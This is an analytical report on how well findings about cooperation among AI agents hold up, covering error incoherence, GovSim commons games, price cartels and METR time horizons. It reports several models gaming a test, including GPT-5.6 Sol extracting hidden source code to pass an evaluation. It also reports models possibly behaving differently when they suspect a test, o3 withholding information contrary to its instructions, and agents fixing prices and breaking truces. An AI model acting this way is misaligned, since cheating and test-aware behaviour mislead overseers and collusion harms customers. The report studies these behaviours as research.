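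On a single pass-or-fail test, error incoherence automatically rises with the pass rate. If a model passes a share p of its attempts, bias² is (1 − p)², variance is p(1 − p) and total error is 1 − p, so error incoherence, which is variance divided by total error, equals p. It is 0.2 for a model that passes 20% of the time and 0.8 for one that passes 80% of the time. The link is looser over many tests, because a model that always passes some and always fails the others has an error incoherence of 0, however many it passes.

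Hägele and colleagues tested the leading reasoning models of summer 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), software problems from GitHub (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being shut down. They collected at least 30 answers to each question to separate bias from variance.

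### Longer reasoning and larger models

Errors became more erratic the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. This held for every type of task and was the study's most robust finding. Part of the reason may be that models reason longer about harder questions, so sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge.

They therefore also split the attempts at each question at the median amount of reasoning, or the median number of actions in the software tasks. The longer attempts had much higher error incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. This comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it does not show that the extra reasoning caused the erratic answers, because a model may reason for longer on attempts in which it is already unsure.

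On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models had lower error incoherence than the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Larger models had less bias and less variance on both easy and hard questions, but on hard questions their variance fell much more slowly than their bias. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest general-knowledge questions, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

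A higher reasoning setting improved accuracy and slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the finding about long attempts, because a larger allowance may help a model find and correct its mistakes, whereas an unusually long attempt may be a sign of trouble. The same setting can produce both short and long attempts, so a lab that records only the setting will miss differences in length.

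Combining attempts helped more. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging ten attempts by the newer model in the example would cut its variance from 0.03 to 0.003 and its error incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.13. But an agent can't average actions it has already taken, so the lab would have to ask it for ten proposed withdrawals and apply only the average.

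### The synthetic optimizer

The experiment closest to a long run did not involve language. Hägele and colleagues trained small models, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each model learned from 20,000 example paths of 4,096 steps. In the test, it took 2,048 steps in a row, each starting where its previous step had ended, so any error changed the starting point of the next step.

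Larger models came closer to the target and followed the right path for longer. But as size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Error incoherence also grew along the path for all sizes. It leveled off earlier for the smallest models, but only because they lost the path and got stuck, making their results less varied. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

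This setup resembles the lab's game in that each step depends on the ones before. But the models had a single fixed goal, no partners and no notes, and they were always shown the next position. They also always picked the most likely next token, so the variation came from 4,096 different starting points and not from chance in their answers. The result shows that size can improve a model's aim faster than its steadiness, but it is little evidence of how often a large language model derails among nine others.

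Hägele and colleagues give a general reason to expect steadiness to lag. Variance builds up over a sequence of steps unless something corrects it, and in the real world correction is often impossible. Correction would make a large difference in the lab's game. If an agent keeps its own running estimate of the stock and adds a random error of about 10 units each round, its estimate will typically be off by about 140 units after 200 rounds. If the agent also sees enough of the true stock to correct a fifth of its error each round, the estimate will typically be off by only about 17 units, however long the game lasts.

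### Objections to the study

Most of the criticism concerns the word "incoherence". The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the technical definition is uninteresting and that the paper and its publicity switch between that definition and the everyday meaning. This is a good objection, because a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores 0, the most coherent score, while an excellent model with a few scattered mistakes can score close to 1. The post also argues that the paper's summary is selective, because error incoherence stayed flat or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments on model size.

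Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism and revised their blog post. They now describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent, and claim only that making models larger doesn't reliably reduce error incoherence. They defend the measure by saying that they care about what errors look like, not how often they occur. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the conference's website still says "incoherence" rather than "error incoherence", so someone who reads only that abstract could easily think the finding is about coherence in long runs.

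The main measure for multiple-choice questions also has a technical problem, because it averages the model's answers in a way that puts almost all the weight on the most common one. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that when this answer is correct, the bias vanishes and the measure counts all of the error as variance. A model that gets a question right in 29 of 30 attempts therefore scores about 1 on it, as does a model that gets it right in 16 of 30 and spreads its mistakes over the other options.

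As models improve, their most common answer will be correct on more questions, which raises the score for reasons that have little to do with how erratic the models are. This effect mainly matters when the model picks a single answer. In their main results for the leading models, Hägele and colleagues asked for a probability for each option instead. They report similar patterns with both formats and with a different measure of error, so the effect probably doesn't explain everything, but it makes comparisons between strong and weak models hard to interpret.

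Critics also remain unconvinced by the comparison of attempts at the same question. On some questions, a short chain of reasoning may plausibly lead to only one or two answers, while a long chain can lead to any of them. The question itself would then make long attempts vary more, whichever model answered it. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate why longer attempts vary more, so their data can't show whether this is the reason. An experiment that lengthened some attempts at random, without changing the question, would come closer to showing the cause.

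Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding about length but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes. A lab would need to know the cause to judge whether a better model is likely to help. An agent that can't choose between two good moves and an agent that has lost its notes could have the same error incoherence, though only the second has a memory problem.

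### What the study implies for long games

Hägele and colleagues did not test groups of agents, and their software agents stopped after at most 250 messages or an hour, whereas a single game in the lab takes 2,000 turns. They also did not measure derailing or recovery, so the lab cannot get d or r from their study. Error incoherence can rise while d falls, as the two models with errors of 0.20 and 0.05 show.

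Error incoherence and coherence loss can also occur without each other. If the scaffold drops the restocking rule at round 120 in every run, all the agents will lose track in the same way, so their error incoherence will be 0 despite severe coherence loss. Conversely, agents that understand the game perfectly may behave differently from run to run. In some games the best strategy is to randomize, and in others one early defection can lead to a long chain of retaliation that doesn't occur in the next run.

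The score also depends on the point from which the lab repeats the run. Suppose the agent's notes give the stock as 900 when it is 400. If the lab saves the game there and asks the agent for the stock 30 times, it will probably get 900 nearly every time, and almost all the error will count as bias. If the lab replays the whole game 30 times, the scaffold may garble the notes in only four or five games, and much of the same error will count as variance. In the first case, averaging the agent's answers would not help, because they all rest on the same bad note.

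Both tests need a right answer to compare with, which Hägele and colleagues name as a limit of their method. Questions about the stock have right answers, so the lab can measure bias and variance in what agents believe about it. But people don't all agree on how much an agent should give up for the group. The lab could choose a target, such as five units a round, but an agent that takes six every time would count as biased whether it was selfish, cautious or following a rule the group had agreed on.

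The study gives the lab a reason to repeat its games more often as models improve, because a handful of games is more likely to miss erratic failures than consistent ones. Its finding about length also suggests that a lab should record how much each agent reasons, since an unusually long turn may be an early sign of failure. The models in the study date from summer 2025, so it is unknown whether either result still holds for the leading models of late 2026.

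Some failures will remain however capable the models become, because they start outside the model. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 runs of one multi-agent system and found that in 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had shut down the agent in charge. The scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed a different agent in 21 of these cases. A better model might trigger the filter less often, but until someone repairs the scaffold, it will still produce a made-up answer whenever the filter shuts down the agent in charge.

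## Sorting cooperation findings by how long they are likely to hold

Suppose a 2024 paper reports that groups of agents ruin a shared resource. The cause may be a weakness that newer models no longer have, a tendency that the next version's training could change, or a rule of the game that would make any player fail. How long the finding holds depends on the cause, so the lab should work out the cause before relying on the paper.

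### Three classes and their tests

Findings about a model's limits describe mistakes that agents make while trying to do the right thing, such as miscalculating how much they can safely take. Findings about dispositions describe how agents treat others when they understand their situation. Findings about the structure of the game describe what the rules make likely or impossible, whoever is playing.

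| The finding is about | Example from the lab's game | Test | Result that shows it has expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's limits | Agents overdraw because they miscalculate what the stock can bear | Rerun the game on a newer model | The newer model no longer makes the mistake |
| A model's dispositions | Agents that know the stock is low still take more than their share | Lengthen the run | Conduct changes in later rounds while agents still describe their situation correctly |
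| The structure of the game | No group can take more than 50 units a round for long | Replace the agents with simple scripted ones | Careful scripts avoid the outcome |

The rerun must use the same environment and scaffold, with enough runs for a fair comparison. Once a model overcomes a limit, later versions usually do too, although a new version can regress, as Claude Opus 4.8 did.

Findings about dispositions need a longer run because agents' early behavior may not last. Agents that share generously for ten rounds may stop after a few betrayals. But a longer run also gives agents more time to lose track of the stock, so the lab still has to ask its regular questions about it. If agents answer incorrectly when their behavior changes, the change probably reflects a coherence limit. If they answer correctly, the original finding described only the opening rounds.

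A disposition that holds up in the longer run is still a finding only about the model version that showed it. Companies generally try to make each version more capable, so limits tend to recede. Nothing comparable determines how a disposition will change, so the next version may keep its agreements more often or less often.

Scripted agents can settle whether an outcome comes from the rules or from the agents, because a script such as "take five units" can't forget the stock or hold a grudge. If careful scripts still lead to the outcome, the rules produce it, and no future model will escape it unless the rules change. If a careful script avoids the outcome, the finding was about the agents. Greedy scripts prove little because they ruin almost any commons. Scripted games cost almost nothing, so the lab can run them before paying for the other two tests.

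### GovSim in 2024

GovSim is a good first case because many later commons games copy its design. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts five agents, all running the same model, in charge of a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below five tons, the lake never recovers. Together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or ten each. A full run lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

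GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of its 15 runs (five in each of three scenarios). Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7% of runs, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 6.7%. The other eight models in the main results never sustained it for the full 12 months, and several used it up in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues attributed most of these collapses to the models' inability to work out how their catches would affect the group over time. How well a model formed beliefs about the other agents correlated strongly (0.83) with how long its groups lasted. Agents also did much better with a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. The prompt told them the amount above which the stock would shrink if everyone took that much, so it included the result of a calculation as well as a moral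 argument.

Another experiment added a newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents after they had had three months to settle on a sustainable pattern. The newcomer's prompt told it to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of full-length runs fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average gain roughly halved. In some runs, the old members talked the newcomer into smaller catches. That result depends partly on GPT-4o, which ran both sides of the conversation. To test how well a new model defends a norm, a lab could use a scripted newcomer with fixed catches, so that it is equally greedy in every test.

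### Reruns on other and newer models

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated GovSim's fishing scenario with three runs per model. Large models kept the fish stock from collapsing with or without the universalization prompt, while smaller models failed without it. This is what we would expect if the prompt makes up for an agent's inability to do the calculation itself, so its benefit in GovSim should fade as models improve.

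Curvo and colleagues also mixed models within a group and found that strong models could lead weaker ones to behave like them. A weak model's limit may therefore not show up in a mixed group, so when the lab retests a finding about limits, it should use the same mix of models as the original study.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a version of the fishing game on eight newer models. The table compares the newer models' results in the standard game, where agents could talk but not make binding rules, with those of earlier models from the same companies.

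| Model in 2024 | Full-length runs | Average months | Model in 2026 | Full-length runs | Average months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 2.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0% | 1.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 12.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 11.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 1.1 | Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 12.0 |

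The 2024 finding that nearly all models ruin the commons has clearly weakened, but the two halves of the table aren't quite comparable. The 2024 figures come from 15 runs per model across three scenarios. The 2026 figures come from five runs per model on the fishing scenario alone, which was the easiest of the three in 2024. Rehm also added a rule that each agent needs seven tons a month and is permanently out of the game if its catch and savings fall short.

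That rule may make the lake easier to preserve. In all five of its runs, GPT-5.4 Mini used 70% of the sustainable harvest with no inequality, so its agents evidently took seven tons each every month. The sustainable catch is ten tons each, so a model can keep the lake full by meeting the stated minimum, without calculating anything. Rerunning the original game, without the minimum, would show whether GPT-5.4 Mini can also find a safe catch by itself.

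The minimum also creates a new way to fail. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, and the lake lasted through every run, but on average only 1.6 of its five agents remained at the end. The others dropped out because they ran short of fish, even though the lake could have fed them all. All five runs would have been full successes by the 2024 measures.

GovSim's original over-usage score is no longer useful, because it can be close to zero even when the group overfishes. It counts a catch as excessive only if a single agent takes more than the whole group could safely take. GPT-4o did this in 10.8% of its decisions, and several weaker models did so in more than 30%. In Rehm's runs the figure never exceeded 1.08%, so he replaced it with the share of rounds in which the group as a whole took too much. By that measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round of the standard game.

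Haiku 4.5's failure also depended on what its agents were able to do. When Rehm let them write laws as short programs and vote on them, four of the five Haiku runs lasted to the end. Across all eight models, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds with nobody running short rose from 52.5% to 75%, but this difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.21). Still, the Haiku runs suggest that a limit depends on both the model and its scaffold, so the lab should record both.

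Even recent studies often use older models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) runs GovSim for the usual 12 simulated months on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2025 or earlier. The lab should therefore sort findings by the age of the models rather than the date of the paper.

### What the rules of a commons fix

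Scripted agents show which parts of the GovSim results come from its arithmetic. If five scripts each take 11 tons a month, one more than the lake can sustain, the stock falls from 100 tons to 90, 70 and 30, and in the fourth month there isn't enough to fill their quotas. A single lapse can also exhaust the stock. If the scripts together take two tons too many in the first month and then return to ten each, the stock falls to 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons and runs out in the sixth month.

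Both collapses come from a fixed quota in a lake where any shortfall doubles every month. Scripts that take half of the current stock hold the lake at 96 tons indefinitely, and scripts that cut their catch to nine tons each for one month restore it in full. The danger of fixed quotas is therefore a structural finding that also applies to the lab's game. The speed of the collapse does not carry over, because the lab's stock grows 5% a round and a shortfall takes about 14 rounds to double. By this measure, GovSim's 12 months correspond to roughly 170 of the lab's rounds.

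Rehm built one version of his game to be unwinnable by fishing alone. The lake's capacity shrinks to 56 tons, which yields 28 tons a month, enough for four agents at seven tons each. If five scripts each take the seven-ton minimum from a lake of 56 tons, the lake holds 42 tons the next month and 14 the month after, and then they run short. GPT-5.4 Mini behaved much like these scripts. In four of the five conditions Rehm tried, all its runs lasted exactly seven rounds.

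A group of five doesn't always fail in this game. Rehm also gave some groups a shared treasury of 100 units, and in ten of those 40 runs all five agents lasted to the end because they passed laws that shared it out. The structural finding is only that fishing can't feed five. Whether a group uses its treasury depends on the model: Qwen 3.5 Flash kept everyone supplied in all five runs, and GPT-5.4 Mini in none.

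Scripts can also show that a finding is less structural than it seems. Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents on a 100-unit pool from five to 100, without letting them talk. With 50 agents, all six standard methods they compared nearly always failed. But 50 scripts that each take one unit use exactly the sustainable 50, so the failure at that size comes from the agents rather than the rules. At 100 agents the rules become an obstacle, because each agent's share is half a unit and catches must be whole numbers. The pool then lasts only if half the agents take one unit and the others take nothing, so identical scripts fail, but scripts that go by each agent's number succeed.

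A result that changes with a game's rules may still depend on the models playing it. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents share a pool that doubles each round, for up to 12 rounds. Groups with equal power kept the pool near capacity, while groups with unequal power collapsed earlier and more often. Only the rules differed, but they also gave the models different roles, and a model playing a king may take more because of how kings behave in its training data. Replacing the models with scripts that have the same powers and a fixed demand for the resource would show how much of the collapse comes from the rules.

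### One bad round in 120

Yuan and colleagues also ran GovSim for 120 rounds instead of the usual 12. Their agents, running on Qwen3.5-35B, used a method called Theory of Scene. Each agent works out a division of labor from what all of them can see, then takes the part that fits its own label (A0 to A4). Over 12 rounds, the pool lasted for an average of 99% of the rounds in the fishing scenario, 72% on the pasture and 84.5% on the river, against 46.5%, 21.3% and 11.7% for agents that simply reasoned and then acted. These are shares of rounds, so they can't be compared with the shares of full-length runs in the table above.

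The scenarios looked very different in the longer runs. In the fishing scenario, the agents kept the pool at capacity until the last few rounds and then used it up. This was their best strategy, because they knew which round was last and the fish had no value afterward. A researcher who checked only whether any fish remained after round 120 would have recorded a failure. Half the pasture runs had ended by round 12, and half the river runs by round 28.

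In nearly every round, the agents took almost exactly the sustainable half of the pool. Each of those early endings came from one round in which they divided the whole pool among themselves instead of half of it. If the chance of this was the same in every round, it was about 5.6% on the pasture and 2.4% on the river. At those rates, only about one pasture run in 1,000 and one river run in 20 would reach round 120.

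The mistaken division is a coherence limit, and a newer model may make it less often, but the damage it causes is structural. Scripts that took half the pool every round, except for one round in which they took all of it, would end the game in the same way. A better model can postpone the collapse, but a round like that would still end the game.

The damage also depends on how many agents make the mistake together. If one agent of five claims a fifth of a full pool, it takes 20 units instead of 10. The group then takes 60, the remaining 40 doubles to 80, and the pool stays at 80 if everyone goes back to taking half. If all five make the mistake in the same round, they take everything. Agents that run on the same model probably tend to make errors together, so this failure is far more dangerous than one would expect from a single agent's error rate.

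### Help that costs nothing

Agents in GovSim give something up when they cooperate, whereas *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* studies cooperation without that sacrifice. Ten agents work for 20 rounds on tasks that each need four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. An agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. Sending is free, and the sender keeps its own copy. Agents earn money only from the tasks they submit themselves, but they are instructed to maximize the revenue of the whole system.

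The study includes scripted agents that ask for everything they lack, send whatever others request and submit tasks as soon as they can. They complete 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The language models complete fewer, and the cause must lie in the agents and their scaffold rather than in the rules.

To separate unwillingness from inability, the researchers then automated half of each agent's job. In one condition, the system sent all requests, and the agents only had to answer them and submit tasks. In the other, the system answered all requests truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives results for six of the eight models as a percentage of what the scripts achieved. The automated conditions lasted 20 rounds.

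| Model | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 79% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 65% | 61% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 50% | 49% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 30% | 25% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 15% | 17% | 25% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10% | 6% | 4% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shares well but is bad at asking for what it needs, which is a capability limit. OpenAI's o3 has the opposite profile. It almost matches the scripts when others' answers are guaranteed, so it understands the task, but it does badly when it only has to answer and submit. In the private notes agents wrote before acting, 39.3% of o3's entries mentioned withholding or bargaining, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent nearly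 tripled o3's output, from 34.4 tasks to 100. A bonus might also help a confused agent by reminding it to share, but this result and the notes together make disposition a likelier explanation than a capability limit.

The case of o3-mini is much less clear, although the study groups it with o3. It reached 50% of the scripts' total in the ordinary game but only 17% when the system sent the requests, even though automation should have made its job easier. In the ordinary game it answered 94.6% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes contained withholding or bargaining language. Each round, the automated system asks every holder of every missing piece, so o3-mini may have been unable to handle the volume. That would be a limit of ability, and the lab should not cite o3-mini as a model that refuses to help.

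Comparing runs of 10, 20 and 30 rounds tests for a disposition, and o3's unhelpfulness mostly passes. Its early confusion eased in the longer runs, but even at 30 rounds it stayed far below the better models. The gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is less stable. Flash did more than twice as well at 10 rounds, but the two were level by 30. DeepSeek-R1, which is not in the table, fell from 76% at 10 rounds to between 41% and 46% at 20 (the study gives two totals), then rose to 68% at 30. Changes that large make any ranking based on a single length doubtful, and even 30 rounds is short compared with the lab's 200.

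Some models also did worse in a larger group. With 20 agents instead of ten, the scripts completed about 400 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro still reached 73% of that, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% to 51%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell to 20%. A finding that holds up in longer runs can therefore still fail in a larger group, so the lab would need to check both before applying it to 100 agents.

The study's best-known claim, that capability does not predict cooperation, rests on a correlation of 0.16 across eight models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. All eight models also date from 2025. The lab can't use the results to predict whether GPT-6 Astra would share information, but it can reuse the method. Automating one half of the exchange at a time would show whether a new model that does badly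 is unable or unwilling to cooperate.

### Price cartels and broken truces

Vending-Bench Arena tests the dispositions of models that can already run a business for a simulated year. Its agents compete, each trying to make as much money as it can. Claude Opus 4.6 responded by forming a price cartel. This required it to contact its rivals, agree on prices and remember them, which would be difficult for an agent that had lost track of its business.

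Later models have not moved steadily toward or away from this behavior. In an internal simulation separate from the Arena, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices in 4 of 12 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 9 of 12. In the Arena in July 2026, Opus 5 broke eleven truces with its competitors, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3, an open model, broke one. Long-run coherence was no longer the main limit on any of these agents, but their conduct still differed between versions, so greater capability alone would not have been enough for the lab to predict how a new model would behave.

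These results also show that "more cooperative" can be ambiguous. Agents that maintain a cartel cooperate very well with each other while their customers pay higher prices. An agent that breaks a price truce betrays its partners, but its customers may get cheaper drinks. Researchers who score such behavior as cooperation or defection have to specify toward whom.

Part of the cartel finding is probably structural, since repetition can sustain a cartel as it does cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose n sellers split the market at a high price, and a seller that undercuts the others wins the whole market for one round, after which a price war eliminates all profits. If π is the total profit per round at the high price and another round follows with probability δ, keeping to the agreement is worth π/(n(1 − δ)) to each seller and undercutting is worth π. The agreement is stable when δ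 is at least 1 − 1/n, which is one half for two sellers and 0.8 for five. Scripts that charge the high price until someone undercuts them would sustain the agreement without exchanging messages.

The agents' instructions told them to pursue profit and nothing else, so it is unclear how much of their conduct reflects the model. An agent that fixes prices under that prompt might stop if the prompt also told it to obey competition law. When Rehm asked agents to vote on laws that would remove one of them from the game, a single sentence of framing raised their approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. The lab would have to run the same market under several prompts to learn whether price-fixing is a stable disposition. If the behavior appears only under the profit-only prompt, the lab should describe it as a response to that instruction.

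The models also showed signs of knowing that they were in a simulation. They may have treated cartels and broken promises as legitimate moves in a game, and might behave better in a real shop. Or they may have suspected a test and behaved better than usual. This awareness can change between versions, so a difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 could reflect how often each model noticed the simulation as well as how each treats competitors. The lab could record which runs contain remarks about being in a simulation and compare conduct with and without them, though models may also notice without mentioning it.

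There are too few runs for firm comparisons. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally inclined to fix prices, a gap as large as 9 against 4 in 12 runs each would still appear about 10% of the time. The lab would need about 25 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The counts of broken truces are even harder to interpret, because a model that makes more truces has more to break. For example, breaking 11 of 40 truces would be a better record than breaking two of three.

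Truces also depend on the rivals, which change as new models enter the market. An agent facing trustworthy competitors gets more chances to betray them than one whose competitors refuse to deal. The lab could remove this difference with scripted rivals that offer every model the same truce on the same day and keep to it until the model breaks it. It could then report the share of truces each version breaks and repeat the test for every new version.

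## Deciding whether to wait for better models

If a future model could play all 200 rounds of the lab's game without losing track of the stock, the lab might do best to postpone its study until that model exists. Astronomers once faced a similar choice because computers were improving so fast that a long calculation could finish sooner if it started later. The lab can start from their solution but needs to adapt it, because better models mainly make long games possible rather than faster.

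### The waiting calculation

The calculation comes from a short, partly humorous 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, and that a group buys one computer and keeps it until the job ends.

Suppose a job would take W months on today's hardware and speed doubles every T months. If the group waits t months before buying, the job takes only W·2^(−t/T) months, so it ends after

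t + W·2^(−t/T) months.

Each extra month of waiting costs a month, while the time it saves shrinks as the wait goes on. The best wait is the one at which the next month saves exactly as much as it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(W·ln 2/T)·2^(−t/T) = 1, and so t = T·log₂(W·ln 2/T).

Waiting saves time only if W is greater than T/ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. For a doubling time of 18 months the limit is 26 months, and Gottbrath and colleagues concluded that any shorter calculation should start at once. A calculation that would take 41.2 months if started now should start after a year, when it would take 26 months and finish about three months sooner.

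With a doubling time of four months, the limit falls to 5.8 months. A group with a 12-month job should then wait 4.2 months and do the work in the next 5.8, finishing at about month 10. This saves only two months, and the saving depends on estimating the doubling time correctly. If speed doubled every seven months instead, a group that waited 4.2 months would finish after 12.1 months, slightly later than if it had started immediately.

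Better models speed up only a small part of a cooperation study. Suppose the lab's study takes 12 months, including three spent reading logs by hand to find derailed agents. If better models halve only that reading time every four months, W is 3, and the lab should start now. Some runs can't get faster at all. Akkil and colleagues tied the clock of their simulated world to New York time, so their 15-day experiment would take 15 days with any model.

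### From speed to horizon

A model that loses track after 50 rounds can't finish a 200-round game by taking longer over it. The lab therefore has no best moment to look for, only a threshold to wait for. If the horizon of available models doubles every T months, the wait is

T·log₂(needed horizon/current horizon).

The logarithm gives the number of doublings, which is 3.3 for a tenfold increase. The table gives the wait in months for three doubling times, all from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

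| Increase needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 times | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| 100 times | 19 | 27 | 47 |

The wait for a tenfold increase more than doubles between the first column and the last, and all three columns assume that growth continues. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the waiting calculation for computer simulations, cautions that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Continued growth in horizons is also an extrapolation, and it too will fail at some point.

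### What METR measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

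METR's estimate of how fast the 50% horizon doubles depends on which models and tasks are included. After enlarging its set of tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. With the older set, the last two figures were 165 and 109 days. The new tasks raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the rise between them steeper. For a lab that needs a tenfold increase, the change from 109 to 89 days shortens the projected wait by about two months.

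The horizons are less certain than their growth rate. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. At a doubling time of four months, horizons would take more than eight months to grow from the lower limit to the upper. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others.

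ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at the four-month rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's strongest professionals tended to take the hardest tasks. If they did, the recorded times understate the length of those tasks, and horizons have grown faster than the published trend.

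For the leading models, the calculation lacks even a reliable starting point, the model's current time horizon. In March, METR (2026) reported that its tasks were becoming too easy to separate the best models, so results depended more on the method of analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

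METR addressed part of the problem in an update on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Deciding whether to trust a neighbor after a broken promise probably has more in common with the judgment tasks than with fixing code, so the lab shouldn't assume that agents will improve at its game as fast as the exponential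 trend suggests.

Evidence from real work points the same way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a critic of fast forecasts, compares benchmark extrapolations with data from inside AI companies. He puts the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark extrapolations are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. Part of the gap was predictable, because a person who knows a project well needs much less time than METR's professionals, who come to each task without that background.

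OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates that agents' success on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete at that low success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth from June to October in the length of task agents can complete 80% of the time. The two findings are compatible if agents are learning to finish more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The lab should give more weight to Naam's finding, because a single mistake can end its game.

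Horizons could also start growing faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI development is moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models are helping. If horizons everywhere doubled every two months instead of every four, a tenfold increase would take under seven months instead of 13. But the estimate covers one company and rests on scores from well-specified tests. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence, so a lab that planned around a seven-month wait would be relying on data that outsiders can't check.

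### Why hours do not convert into rounds

If a person needs one minute for each decision in the lab's game, one player's 200 rounds take three hours and 20 minutes, well under 16 hours. All ten players' decisions together take more than 33 hours, beyond the range that METR's older tasks measure reliably. METR's method doesn't specify which figure to use, and neither is a sound basis for predicting whether the best models can already play the whole game.

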